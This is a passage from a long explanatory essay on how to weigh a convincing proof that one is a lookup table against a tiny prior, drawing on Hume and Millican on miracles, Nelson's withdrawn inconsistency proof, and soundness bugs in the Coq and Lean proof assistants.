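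On the other side, McDermott argues that a table keeps the mental states of the model it came from, because no single step of the conversion would remove them. But he deliberately leaves felt experience out of the argument, so it supports the idea that a table could have beliefs more than the idea that it could feel anything. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects to making consciousness depend on where a table came from. The commenter questions how only one of two physically identical tables could be conscious if one came from a model of a person and the other came about by chance.

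If Finney is right that a table passes on the mind that filled it, the experiences may have taken place while the builders were running their model. In that case, you might be that model, and you would be right to deny that you are a table, even though your replies later went into one. But Yudkowsky notes that most of the people created this way would live in chaos, because the builders have to try every possible sequence of inputs. Your experience is orderly, which gives you some reason to doubt that you are one of them.

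In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (2026), julianrdcosta objects to Hoel's use of imaginary tables and argues that a table large enough to behave like a person would have to be conscious if anyone could build it. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. Nobody could build such a table, so scientists could never observe its behaviour or infer anything from it. Any behaviour we do observe that looks conscious, julianrdcosta argues, must come from something with a non-trivial internal structure.

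In a reply below the post, a commenter who appears to be Hoel objects that this makes falsification depend on our resources. If we could precisely describe a machine that would refute general relativity, the theory would be in trouble even if the machine were too big to build. The commenter also points out that the paper uses other substitutes besides lookup tables, such as simple neural networks.

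Whoever is right about Hoel's test, the post doesn't justify its title. It gives a reason to expect internal structure, but a weather simulation has plenty of that and few people think it conscious. The post also doesn't help you estimate q, because it relies on the same storage limits as the size argument. If you are a GLUT, those limits are wrong and the post's argument no longer applies.

The chance q that a lookup table has experiences like yours is uncertain, but it probably isn't small enough to matter much. If you put it at one in five, the prior falls from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 5 trillion. Even if you are nearly sure that tables feel nothing, you should allow for a mistake in the philosophy, as you did for the physics. If that makes q one in a thousand, the prior falls to 1 in a quadrillion. Once you have used your experience to lower the prior, you can't count it again when you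 weigh the scans.

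## Weigh the proof against the prior

The prior of 10^-12 mostly reflects the chance that the argument from the table's size is mistaken. Overcoming it would take very strong evidence, and a proof seems to be the strongest there could be. If a proof's premises are true and every step follows, its conclusion is true, however improbable it looked beforehand. So weighing a proof against a prior can seem confused.

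### Why a proof seems to leave nothing to weigh

Standard probability theory appears to support this thought. One of its axioms gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including every theorem that follows from logic alone. The axioms also imply that a conclusion is at least as probable as its premises taken together. Both rules apply no matter how hard it is to see that something follows. Philosophers call the idealising assumption behind this logical omniscience. It says that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, and so would never learn anything from a proof.

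Real people learn from proofs. Before you worked out 37 times 48, you might have been 90 per cent sure that the answer was 1,776. Under the standard theory, you should already have been certain.

Defenders of the theory often use Dutch book arguments, which are based on bets. If you are 90 per cent sure that the product is 1,776, you should think 90 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. A bookmaker could buy that ticket from you and be certain to gain 10 pence. Defenders conclude that it is irrational to have probabilities that break the axioms, because a bookmaker can make you lose whatever happens.

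The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that this reasoning establishes less than it seems to, because the loss is certain only to someone who knows the product. It is hardly irrational to risk a loss that, for all you know, might not happen. He proposed that you have to assign probability 1 to a logical truth only if you know that it is a logical truth. Until then, your probabilities only need to be consistent over the possibilities you haven't ruled out, even if a better mathematician could rule some of them out.

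Hacking's proposal allows you to be unsure of a theorem but doesn't specify how sure to be. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers one answer, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities as it computes. In Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, the statements include famous unsolved problems and claims about the outputs of programs that would take far too long to run.

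Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) base the idea on a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50 per cent. Traders look for mispriced shares. Roughly, the prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on its losses can keep making money forever. Suppose a slow program has printed an even number every time anyone has run it. A trader could profit by betting that the next number will be even too, unless shares in that statement were already expensive. The price therefore rises long before anyone can compute the next number or prove anything about the program.

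*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes a market where traders buy shares in statements while a theorem prover gradually lists what it has proved. If the prover shows that P and Q are not both true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total. A statement that the prover will never settle can keep a price between zero and $1, and the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1. Once the prover lists a statement, anyone who buys a share in it for less than $1 makes a riskless profit, so its price has to approach $1.

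The market can therefore give a theorem a probability between 0 and 1 before the proof arrives. But it assumes that the prover makes no mistakes, and you can't assume that about the hospital team. Their case reached you through a scanner, several people and your own reading of the evidence, any of which could have introduced an error.

### What you actually observe

You have observed only that a text, some scans and a demonstration look conclusive to you, not that the proof is sound. They could look conclusive whether or not you are a lookup table. This observation has a likelihood ratio like any other.

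A sound proof that you are a GLUT can exist only if you are one. So before you saw any evidence, the probability that someone would show you a sound proof was at most 10^-12. That limit didn't apply to the probability that someone would show you an unsound proof whose flaw you couldn't find.

Take it as given that a research team has set out to prove that you are a table. Suppose the team would produce a convincing proof with probability 0.5 if you were one, and with probability 10^-3 if you weren't. Call the second figure the false-proof rate. It has to cover honest mistakes and tricks alike. Then:

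posterior odds = 10^-12 × (0.5 / 10^-3) = 5 × 10^-10

Out of 10^15 people in your position, this prior implies that about a thousand would be lookup tables, and about 500 of those would receive a convincing proof. One in a thousand of the others would also receive one, which is about a trillion people. If all you know is that you hold a convincing proof, the odds that you are a table are 500 to a trillion, or 1 to 2 billion. The proof has raised the odds by a factor of 500, but you should still be almost certain that it is wrong.

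Hardly anyone has been shown a convincing proof that they are a lookup table, mainly because hardly any team has tried to produce one. The rarity of such proofs is therefore little evidence that a false-proof rate of one in a thousand is far too high. If you also count people nobody has investigated, that rate falls, but so does the probability that someone who really is a lookup table would be shown a proof. The ratio of the two probabilities need not change much.

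To bring the odds up to even, the team would need a false-proof rate of:

10^-12 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^-13

This is one convincing but mistaken proof in every two trillion attempts. Missed cases matter much less, as with the smoke alarm, because the posterior odds would only double even if the team never missed a real table.

Checking the proof helps much more. Suppose an expert who reads it would approve any correct proof, and would miss an error in a mistaken one 1 time in 100. The expert's approval is then 100 times as probable if the proof is correct, so it multiplies the odds by 100. If several experts check the proof independently, the odds rise quickly:

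| Checks passed | Odds that you are a table |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| 3 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.05, or 1 to 20 |
| 5 | 5 to 1 |

After four checks you should still think the proof is probably wrong, and after five you should think it is probably right. Five checks are not many, so a prior of one in a trillion is easier to overcome than it sounds. But the table assumes that each expert has an independent chance of catching any error, which would not be true if a deceiver had prepared the evidence to pass every check.

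### Hume's rule

David Hume gave a similar rule in "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken. He believes the report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event.

A purported proof is like testimony because its author vouches for the premises and the steps. Under Hume's rule, you should therefore believe the hospital team only if it would be more miraculous for them to be mistaken or lying than for your skull to contain a lookup table.

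Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, shows how to put the rule in terms of probability. Let m be the probability of the event before anyone reports it. Let f be the probability that this kind of witness gets things wrong, and assume that f is the same whatever the witness is reporting. Then:

P(the event happens and the witness reports it) = m × (1 − f)

P(it doesn't happen but the witness reports it) = (1 − m) × f

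The report is more likely true than false if the first of these is larger. Multiplying out and cancelling the common term, mf, leaves a simple condition:

f < m

So you should believe the witness only if a false report is less probable than the event itself, much as Hume wrote.

Millican applies the rule to a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the wrong answer 1 time in 1,000, whether or not the patient has the condition. In a population of a billion, 1,000 people have the condition and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 people who don't have it. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people guess that the chance is very high because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

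### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who had written an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, objected that we constantly break Hume's rule and are right to do so. We believe a newspaper that reports the winning number in a lottery, although the odds against that number were enormous. Price thought that if a witness has no motive to deceive and is wrong 1 time in 10, the witness's report is 90 per cent likely to be true, however improbable the event.

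Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), tests this with a calculation that goes back to Laplace. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and a witness who names the wrong number 1 time in 10 announces that ticket 79 has won. Hume's rule, in the form f < m, tells you to reject the report, since 1 in 10 is far more than 1 in 10,000. But when the witness makes a mistake, any of the 9,999 losing numbers might come out, and 79 is only one of them. So the probabilities are:

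true report of 79: 1/10,000 × 9/10 = 0.00009

false report of 79: 9,999/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/9,999 = 0.00001

The report is nine times as likely to be true as false, so its probability of being true is 90 per cent, as Price expected. The number of tickets cancels out, so the result would be the same for a lottery with a million tickets.

Sports reports work the same way. In April 1967 the horse Foinavon won the Grand National at 100 to 1 after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Millican makes the pessimistic assumption that 1 in 20 BBC announcements of this kind contained a mistake. That error rate is much higher than the prior probability that this horse would win in this way, but listeners were right to believe the announcement, because an announcer who got the result wrong was unlikely to come up with that particular story.

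Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, concludes that Hume overlooked how many ways a report can be false. In a draw with four possible results, a report can be false in three ways, and if these are equally likely, Hume's rule requires a witness about three times as reliable as necessary. In the lottery, it requires an error rate below 1 in 10,000, although any rate below 1 in 2 would make the report more likely true than false. Millican therefore redefines f in the rule as the probability of a false report of that particular event, given that it didn't happen. Under the revised rule, you should believe a report of an improbable event only if f is lower than the probability of the event.

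If the witness in the lottery example has bet on 79 and every false report names that number, the probability of a false report of 79 rises from 0.00001 to almost 0.1, and the chance that 79 really won falls to about 1 in 1,100. Price's claim can also fail when nobody has a motive to lie. In Earman's example, an urn contains one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who misjudges the colour 1 time in 10 reports that someone has drawn the white one. A witness who misjudges a black ball can only call it white, so the report has just 1 chance in 112 of being true.

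Some mathematics is like the lottery. If an accountant adds up a thousand invoices and gets £48,317.26, that exact total was very improbable beforehand, but a mistake would probably have produced a different figure. You can therefore trust the total about as much as you trust the accountant. A proof of a conclusion chosen in advance is more like the urn, or the witness with a bet on 79. If the hospital team set out to prove that you are a lookup table and made a mistake that nobody noticed, they would still end up with a convincing proof of it.

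If the team found the device by accident during a routine scan, the case becomes somewhat more like the lottery. A faulty scanner could produce countless wrong images, and very few would look like a storage device. But the duplicate and the printout came later, from people who already believed in the table and wanted to convince you of it.

The false-proof rate of 10^-3 already takes this into account, because it is the probability of a convincing proof of this particular claim if the claim is false. That rate is a billion times the prior of 10^-12, so the team fails Millican's revised rule by that factor. Even passing the rule would not quite be enough. With a false-proof rate of 8 × 10^-13 the team would pass, but the posterior odds would still be less than even, at about 0.6, because the team finds a convincing proof for only half of real tables.

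Earman concludes from the urn that any witness who might be wrong could tell you a story too improbable to believe from that witness. But however improbable a story is, some possible witness could make it credible, unless its prior is zero. In the same way, you can reject the hospital team's present proof and still accept that a better one could convince you.

### Is the rule empty?

Earman has a low opinion of Hume's essay, and one of his charges is that the rule is trivial. In his reading, "the event" means the event given that the witness has reported it, and "the falsehood of the testimony" means that the event didn't happen, again given the report. The rule then becomes:

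P(event | report) > P(no event | report)

This is the same as saying that the event is more likely than not once you have heard the report. Nobody would deny it, but it doesn't help you work out whether the condition holds. George Campbell, who published a reply to Hume in 1762, called the rule a most certain truth of very little significance.

Millican answers that Earman has left out Hume's words "of such a kind", which describe the testimony. Hume considers the strength of that kind of testimony apart from the event it reports. He therefore compares how often this kind of witness is wrong with how improbable the event was beforehand, and you can estimate each separately. The rule isn't as empty as Earman thinks, because it can correct the mistake made by the patient with the positive test.

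The reply answers the charge of triviality, but it has drawbacks. Hume's rule is informative only if a witness's reliability doesn't depend on what the witness reports, and the lottery shows that it often does. Millican accepts that the original rule fails except in a limited range of mostly artificial cases. His revision requires the probability of a false report of one particular event, which Hume's essay doesn't show how to calculate. The revision still keeps the useful idea of estimating that probability and the prior separately before comparing them. A reader impressed by the logic of the hospital team's proof might otherwise never consider how easily such a proof could be wrong.

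Earman also accuses Hume of making discovery impossible. He reads Hume as giving probability 1 to any law of nature that all past experience supports. An exception would then have probability zero, and no evidence could raise that probability. But physicists have watched enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still pay for experiments to look for proton decay. Hume's critics liked to cite an Indian prince who has never known cold weather and refuses to believe that water can turn solid.

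Millican thinks Earman has misread Hume here too. In a letter of 1761, Hume wrote that proofs from experience come in different strengths and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one, which would make no sense if they all gave probability 1. Even if Earman is right about Hume, his criticism doesn't apply to a prior of 10^-12, which five good checks could overcome.

### How much extra witnesses add

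Hume was inconsistent about large numbers of witnesses. He would believe in eight days of darkness over the whole Earth in 1600 if authors in every language agreed it had happened. But if Queen Elizabeth's physicians, the court and Parliament all announced that she had died and returned to the throne a month later, he would have no inclination to believe it.

The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any miracle, provided that each tells the truth more often than not. Earman gives a more precise version. Suppose each witness reports the event with probability p if it happened and q if it didn't. If N witnesses all report it, and their reports are independent of one another once you fix whether the event happened, then:

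posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^N

If p and q are equal, the witnesses provide no evidence, however many there are. If q is larger, each new witness makes the event less credible. If p is larger, enough witnesses can overcome any prior above zero, even if each is quite likely to report an event that didn't happen.

Suppose the hospital team shows its proof to poor checkers, who approve 90 per cent of correct proofs but also 60 per cent of mistaken ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that the proof is right by only 1.5. Even so, starting from posterior odds of 5 × 10^-10, 53 approvals would be enough to make the proof more likely right than wrong.

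Millican objects that the witnesses must be independent and that you must know they are. When members of one religion report a miracle in its favour, it is nearly always more reasonable to suspect that they influenced one another than to believe the miracle happened. Earman's formula is correct, but it applies only if you can rule out such influence.

Even a modest doubt about independence makes a great difference. Go back to the five expert checks, which together multiplied the odds by 10 billion. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only the first expert really read the proof and the others copied the verdict. The probability that a mistaken proof gets five approvals is then:

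0.9 × (1/100)^5 + 0.1 × (1/100) ≈ 1/1,000

The five approvals now multiply the odds by only about 1,000, which leaves the odds at 5 × 10^-7, or 1 to 2 million. Adding more experts would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the remaining risk is that the experts copied. It would help more to find out whether each of them checked the proof independently.

### Where the numbers come from

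You can use Bayes' rule to update a prior with a likelihood ratio, but not to choose the prior and ratio you start with. Earman makes this point about a believer and a sceptic who disagree over how often religious witnesses are deceived. Both can obey every rule of probability and still reach opposite conclusions about the same miracle. On one view, which Earman favours, a rational person's probabilities need only obey those rules. On another, they must also match observed frequencies where these exist.

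Suppose two people agree about the hospital team and the five independent checks, but one starts with a prior of 10^-9 and the other with 10^-15. After the checks, the first gives odds of 5,000 to 1 that you are a table, while the second gives odds of 1 to 200. Both multiplied their odds by the same amount, so the first person's odds are still a million times the second's. Two more independent checks would persuade the second person too, raising their odds to 50 to 1. If they also disagree about whether the experts copied from one another, further approvals may never lead them to agree.

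Frequencies would help if you knew which cases to count. Earman notes that religious enthusiasts in general may often be wrong about miracles, while a group determined to keep false miracles out of its records might rarely be wrong. The hospital team also belongs to many groups, including people who publish brain scans, people who claim revolutionary discoveries and people who ask patients to come back for a demonstration. These groups probably produce convincing but false proofs at very different rates. Measuring a rate as low as 5 × 10^-13 directly would take records of trillions of attempts, so any figure that small has to come from multiplying the failure rates of separate checks and assuming they are independent.

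The calculation also requires the right frequency, which is how often an attempt to prove a false claim produces a convincing proof. The retraction rate for medical papers that Ord and colleagues cited, at least 0.1 per cent, is not good support for a false-proof rate of 10^-3, because it describes how many published papers are bad. Millican warns against confusing these two kinds of probability. Most medical papers reach conclusions that were fairly plausible to begin with, so a low share of bad ones is little evidence about the reliability of a proof that you are a lookup table.

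## Look for a hidden error: lessons from proofs of absurd arithmetic

A convincing proof of a false claim contains either a trick or a hidden error. A hidden error is an honest mistake that nobody has noticed, either in the proof or in their own reading of it. Arithmetic is good for studying hidden errors because people have produced persuasive proofs of arithmetic conclusions that everyone knows are false.

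### A proof that 1 = 2

A well-known classroom puzzle starts from two equal numbers, neither of them zero:

1. Let a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Replace a with b: 2b = b.
7. Divide both sides by b: 2 = 1.

You might read all seven lines and find no error, but that wouldn't be a good reason to wonder whether 1 equals 2. Everything you have ever counted supports your belief that they differ, while your confidence in the seven lines depends on having read them once, and you sometimes make mistakes in algebra. You can therefore conclude that one of the lines is wrong before you know which.

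The mistake is in line 5. Since a and b are equal, a − b is zero, and you can't divide by zero. Even if you had forgotten that rule, you could find the line by putting 1 in place of both letters and working out the two sides. Line 2 becomes 1 = 1, lines 3 and 4 become 0 = 0, and line 5 becomes 2 = 1, so the step from line 4 to line 5 turns a true statement into a false one.

Finding the faulty step hardly changes your belief that 1 and 2 are different, but it does remove the reason to doubt the other steps. Until you find it, the error could be in factorising, or in something else you use all the time. You also learn to recognise the same mistake elsewhere. If you could cancel a zero from both sides, you could get from 5 × 0 = 9 × 0 to 5 = 9, and prove any two numbers equal.

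A mistake in a proof removes the support that the proof seemed to give its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Someone could divide by zero on the way to 2 + 2 = 4. If you found a fatal mistake in the hospital team's proof, the odds that you are a lookup table would drop from 5 × 10^-10 to roughly the prior of 10^-12, though you would have disbelieved the team either way.

### Nelson's proof that arithmetic is inconsistent

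Professional mathematicians can face the same situation. In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a Princeton professor, announced that he was writing up a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning its axioms lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. He claimed that even a small fragment of a much weaker system, primitive recursive arithmetic, was inconsistent. He posted an outline and part of a book called *Elements*.

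Other mathematicians doubted the claim before they found anything wrong with it. In *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, Baez (2011) called it a long shot. The blog post *Radical predicativism* (2011) reprinted the announcement, and its author obviously expected someone to find a flaw.

Nelson's outline used Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Armstrong applied to his polynomials. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent system of arithmetic there is a limit, ℓ, such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than ℓ. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print the string. With ℓ large enough, that program would be shorter than ℓ, so the string's complexity would be less than ℓ, contradicting the proof.

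Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had combined this theorem with a counting argument. There are 2^(ℓ+1) strings of ℓ + 1 bits, but only 2^(ℓ+1) − 1 programs of ℓ bits or fewer, so at least one of the strings has a complexity above ℓ. Let μ be the number of such strings. If μ were 1, you could run the short programs until they had produced all the other strings, and so prove that the remaining one had a complexity above ℓ. Chaitin's theorem rules this out for a consistent system, so μ is at least 2. The same reasoning then rules out 2, 3 and so on, until μ would have to be larger than the total number of strings.

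A system can carry out this argument only if it can prove its own consistency, since Chaitin's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Nelson thought he could avoid proving full consistency by considering only proofs whose logic stayed below a fixed level of complication, because a weak system can prove that such proofs never lead to a contradiction. If the counting argument still worked with only these proofs, arithmetic would be contradictory.

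The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the outline was too sketchy to be a full proof, but that he could reconstruct enough of it to see "where the error in reasoning is going to be". He objected that the argument used so many levels of complication that describing some of them would take more than ℓ bits, so Chaitin's theorem would no longer apply. On 28 September, the day after Baez's post, Nelson (2011) quoted the objection in *inconsistency of P* and rejected it, writing that as far as he knew, nobody had defined the Kolmogorov complexity of a theory.

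Three days later Nelson accepted that he was wrong. Tao and, independently, Daniel Tausk had found an error that Nelson called irreparable. If μ is 1, there is an uncomplicated proof that the last string has a complexity above ℓ. But the search program stops at the first proof it finds, which might be a shorter one with much more complicated logic. Nelson had no limit on how complicated that proof could be, so it might not be one that he could show to be safe. He thanked both men and withdrew his claim. A commenter on *Another oops moment* admired the retraction's lack of drama.

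The logician Friedman (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, then asked how an incorrect proof had got through a proof checker, since Nelson had said that a program had checked his work. The program had checked 733 axioms, definitions and theorems in 93 seconds, according to an extract from Nelson's outline in *Here we go again* (2011), but these came from the part of the book he had already written. Nelson answered Friedman that the outline was only a plan for future work, and that Tao and Tausk had found an error in the plan. The program therefore hadn't checked the part containing the error.

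Raatikainen (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, suspected that Tao and Tausk had missed the real flaw, because some of what they said about Chaitin's theorem seemed plainly false to him. He still wasn't inclined to believe that arithmetic was inconsistent. People can be right that a proof fails while disagreeing about where it fails.

### Why arithmetic can't prove itself consistent

Nelson ended his withdrawal by saying that the consistency of Peano arithmetic remains an open problem. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

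Gödel found a way to encode formulas and proofs as numbers. "Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1" then becomes a statement about numbers, which mathematicians call Con. His second incompleteness theorem says that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove Con. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic has no proof of G.
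2. Suppose Peano arithmetic did prove G. It could then check that proof and conclude that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So it would be inconsistent.
3. It follows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of G, which makes G true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves "if Con, then G".
4. If it also proved Con, it would therefore prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

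Even if Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, the proof would give us little reason to trust the system. In ordinary logic, you can derive anything from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency.

Mathematicians have proved Con by other means. In set theory you can construct the natural numbers and show that they satisfy all of Peano's axioms, which therefore can't contradict one another. Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic can't prove. But someone who seriously doubts arithmetic may also doubt these extra assumptions. In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said he seriously suspected that someone might one day find an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic (Chow, *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, 2018). A reader commenting on Landsburg's *Big news* (2011) pointed out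 that people could have defended Cantor's set theory with the same kind of argument before Russell found a contradiction in it.

We therefore have strong but inconclusive evidence that Peano arithmetic will never yield 0 = 1. Its axioms seem obviously true of counting, proofs from outside the system support them, and generations of mathematicians have used them without meeting a contradiction. A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong discussion *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* put the probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent at about 0.995 after hearing of Nelson's claim, not much different from before.

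You should be much surer that 0 and 1 are different numbers. If Nelson had been right, people would have had to give up an axiom rather than believe that 0 = 1, and his outline ended with remarks on how to do modern mathematics in a consistent theory. When an argument is valid but its conclusion is absurd, you have a reason to reject a premise. The hospital team could likewise reason flawlessly from a false premise about what its scanner detects.

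### A theorem and its counterexample

Even if you can dismiss Nelson's proof before finding the flaw, you can't dismiss every argument against something you are sure of, as an example from Voevodsky's own career shows. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures that mathematicians use to describe shapes. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that the theorem could not be true. He claimed to have a counterexample, but he couldn't say where the mistake in the published proof was.

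It therefore wasn't clear whether Simpson had made a mistake or Kapranov and Voevodsky had. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper. Voevodsky's *Publications* now has a warning beside his paper with Kapranov, noting that Simpson showed its main theorem to be false.

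Simpson was right even though he couldn't point to the faulty step, because a counterexample refutes a theorem even if nobody knows where its proof went wrong. So if the hospital team challenges you to name the mistake in its proof, you can still disbelieve the proof without naming one.

But Voevodsky rejected Simpson's argument because he was sure its conclusion was false, as you do with the proof that 1 = 2, and he was wrong. His certainty came from a difficult proof he had helped write, which was no more reliable than Simpson's. Your certainty that 1 and 2 differ doesn't depend on any one proof. Before you reject an argument without finding its flaw, you should ask what your confidence depends on. In the lookup-table case, it depends on the size and origin arguments, which are far easier to check than Voevodsky's proof.

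The fact that many people have read a proof also adds little confidence if they all took it for granted. In 2000, Voevodsky found a gap in one of his own papers from the early 1990s while lecturing on it. According to *Homotopy type theory*, he was shocked that none of the many groups that had studied the paper had noticed. He was able to prove a weaker result and recover the main conclusions from it.

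### How errors add up

Long proofs can fail even if their authors are very careful. Suppose that each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an error, and that the steps are independent. The probability that a proof of 500 steps is sound is:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a 693-step proof is more likely than not to contain an error. To be 99 per cent sure that a 500-step proof has no errors, you would need an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 steps.

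Hume used a similar example in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that merchants seldom trust a long set of accounts just because the accountant is skilled. They arrange the accounts so that mistakes show up, which makes the result more probable than the accountant's skill alone could. Similarly, he thought, mathematicians never fully trust a new proof at first, but grow more confident each time they go over it, and again when their friends and then scholars at large approve.

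Hume added that a long sum is a series of simple additions. If you shorten it one number at a time, you never reach a point where probability turns into certainty. He concluded that even a simple addition is only very probable. You can accept his point about long sums without going that far, since a tiny chance of error in each addition is enough to make a long sum uncertain.

Nobody has measured the error rate of published mathematics well. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that anecdotal evidence suggests as many as a third of the papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes, including false theorems. An error rate of 0.1 per cent per step in papers of about 400 steps would produce that result. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard worries that new proofs depend on older ones that few people have checked in detail. A single proof might cite twenty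 papers, some of them a thousand pages long. But he also told an audience there was only a very small chance that some of the great structures of mathematics have unsound foundations, as reported in Vice's *Un teórico de los números teme que todo lo que sabemos sobre las matemáticas esté mal*.

These two opinions are compatible, because many errors do little harm. Mathematicians can often repair the faulty step, as Voevodsky did in 2000, or reach the same theorem by another route. They are also more likely to notice a mistake that leads to an implausible result. If an accountant calculates that a corner shop made a billion pounds last week, she will check her figures, but she may never look for an error of £40.

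The figure of 0.61 applies to 500-step proofs in general, before you consider their conclusions. A proof that 1 = 2 is certainly unsound, even if it has only seven steps, each of a kind that people get right 99.9 per cent of the time. The hospital team's improbable conclusion likewise counts against its proof.

### Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written out in full in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, has to approve every step. The kernel is as reliable at the end of a long proof as at the start, so the error rate per step is almost zero. But if the kernel itself has a bug, it can accept a proof of anything.

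This happened in Coq, a widely used proof assistant. When you define a type of object in Coq, you list the basic ways to make one, called constructors. A type for the days of the week would have seven. Until 2015, the part of Coq that evaluated expressions quickly could treat two different constructors as the same if a type had more than 256 of them. From that false equality you can derive a contradiction, and then anything else. Claret's *A proof of false in Coq* packaged the trick so that users could prove any statement in one line. Coq's list of the unproved axioms the proof relied on was empty.

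Coq's official record of critical bugs lists about fifty that the developers have fixed. Many are rated unlikely to affect anyone by chance, but one gave wrong results for every calculation with a certain kind of large number on 32-bit computers. Coq comes with a separate checker that lacks the fast evaluator, so the 2015 bug didn't affect it. A developer found another bug by running this checker on an existing library of proofs. One of the files that test Coq for old bugs recreates a bug that let it accept a proof that 1 = 2.

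Such bugs still turn up. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026) describes one in Rocq, as Coq is now called, that let it wrongly accept a definition that runs forever. The result was a number equal to its own successor, and subtracting the number from both sides gives 0 = 1. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72704* describes a second way to obtain such a number. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* described another proof of a contradiction and listed no fix.

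In July 2025, Sweeney asked users of Lean, another proof assistant, about a file containing a purported proof of the Collatz conjecture (*Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, 2025). Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. The conjecture is that if you keep doing this you will always reach 1, and nobody has proved it in nearly a century. Michael Rothgang replied that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible to him. He tried the code only after that, and found that it wouldn't start.

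A year later Lean accepted a disproof of the same conjecture. Ramana Kumar produced it with the help of AI and published it on 25 July 2026. It also passed nanoda, a Lean proof checker written independently in a different programming language. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and a week-old version of nanoda inspected that part but wrongly accepted it. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had copied the faulty part of the design from Lean. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

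The Lean (2026) release notes record a different kernel bug fixed only a few days earlier. An August release of Lean fixed several more, and nanoda had accepted one of the false proofs. In September, Lean fixed three bugs that people had found by using AI to attack the kernel. Lean also has weak points outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents an absurdly short proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in how it cut up text.

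This doesn't make computer-checked proofs unreliable in ordinary use. For instance, someone could trigger the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof only by bypassing Lean's usual checks and sending a definition straight to the kernel. An honest mathematician is very unlikely to do that by accident and end up with a false theorem. But a check that almost never fails by accident can still fail when someone is trying to beat it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found similar bugs in many other proof assistants, and that another could appear tomorrow.

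### Checking the hospital team's proof

The same methods can help you look for an error in the argument that you are a lookup table. You can start by testing the team's method where you already know the answer, as you did with the letters a and b. You could give the team two sealed boxes, one with a chip that stores all 10,000 products from the multiplication table and one with a chip that calculates them. If the team finds a table in both boxes using its scans and software, you have found an error and can stop looking.

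Such tests have exposed faulty methods in real research. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they left out a standard statistical correction, the scans seemed to show activity in the fish's brain. The hospital team would learn more from a long series of boxes than from two. If the team tests 300 boxes that contain no table and its method never reports one, the method's rate of false alarms on such boxes is probably below 1 per cent. That would be useful to know, but overcoming the prior would require a far lower rate.

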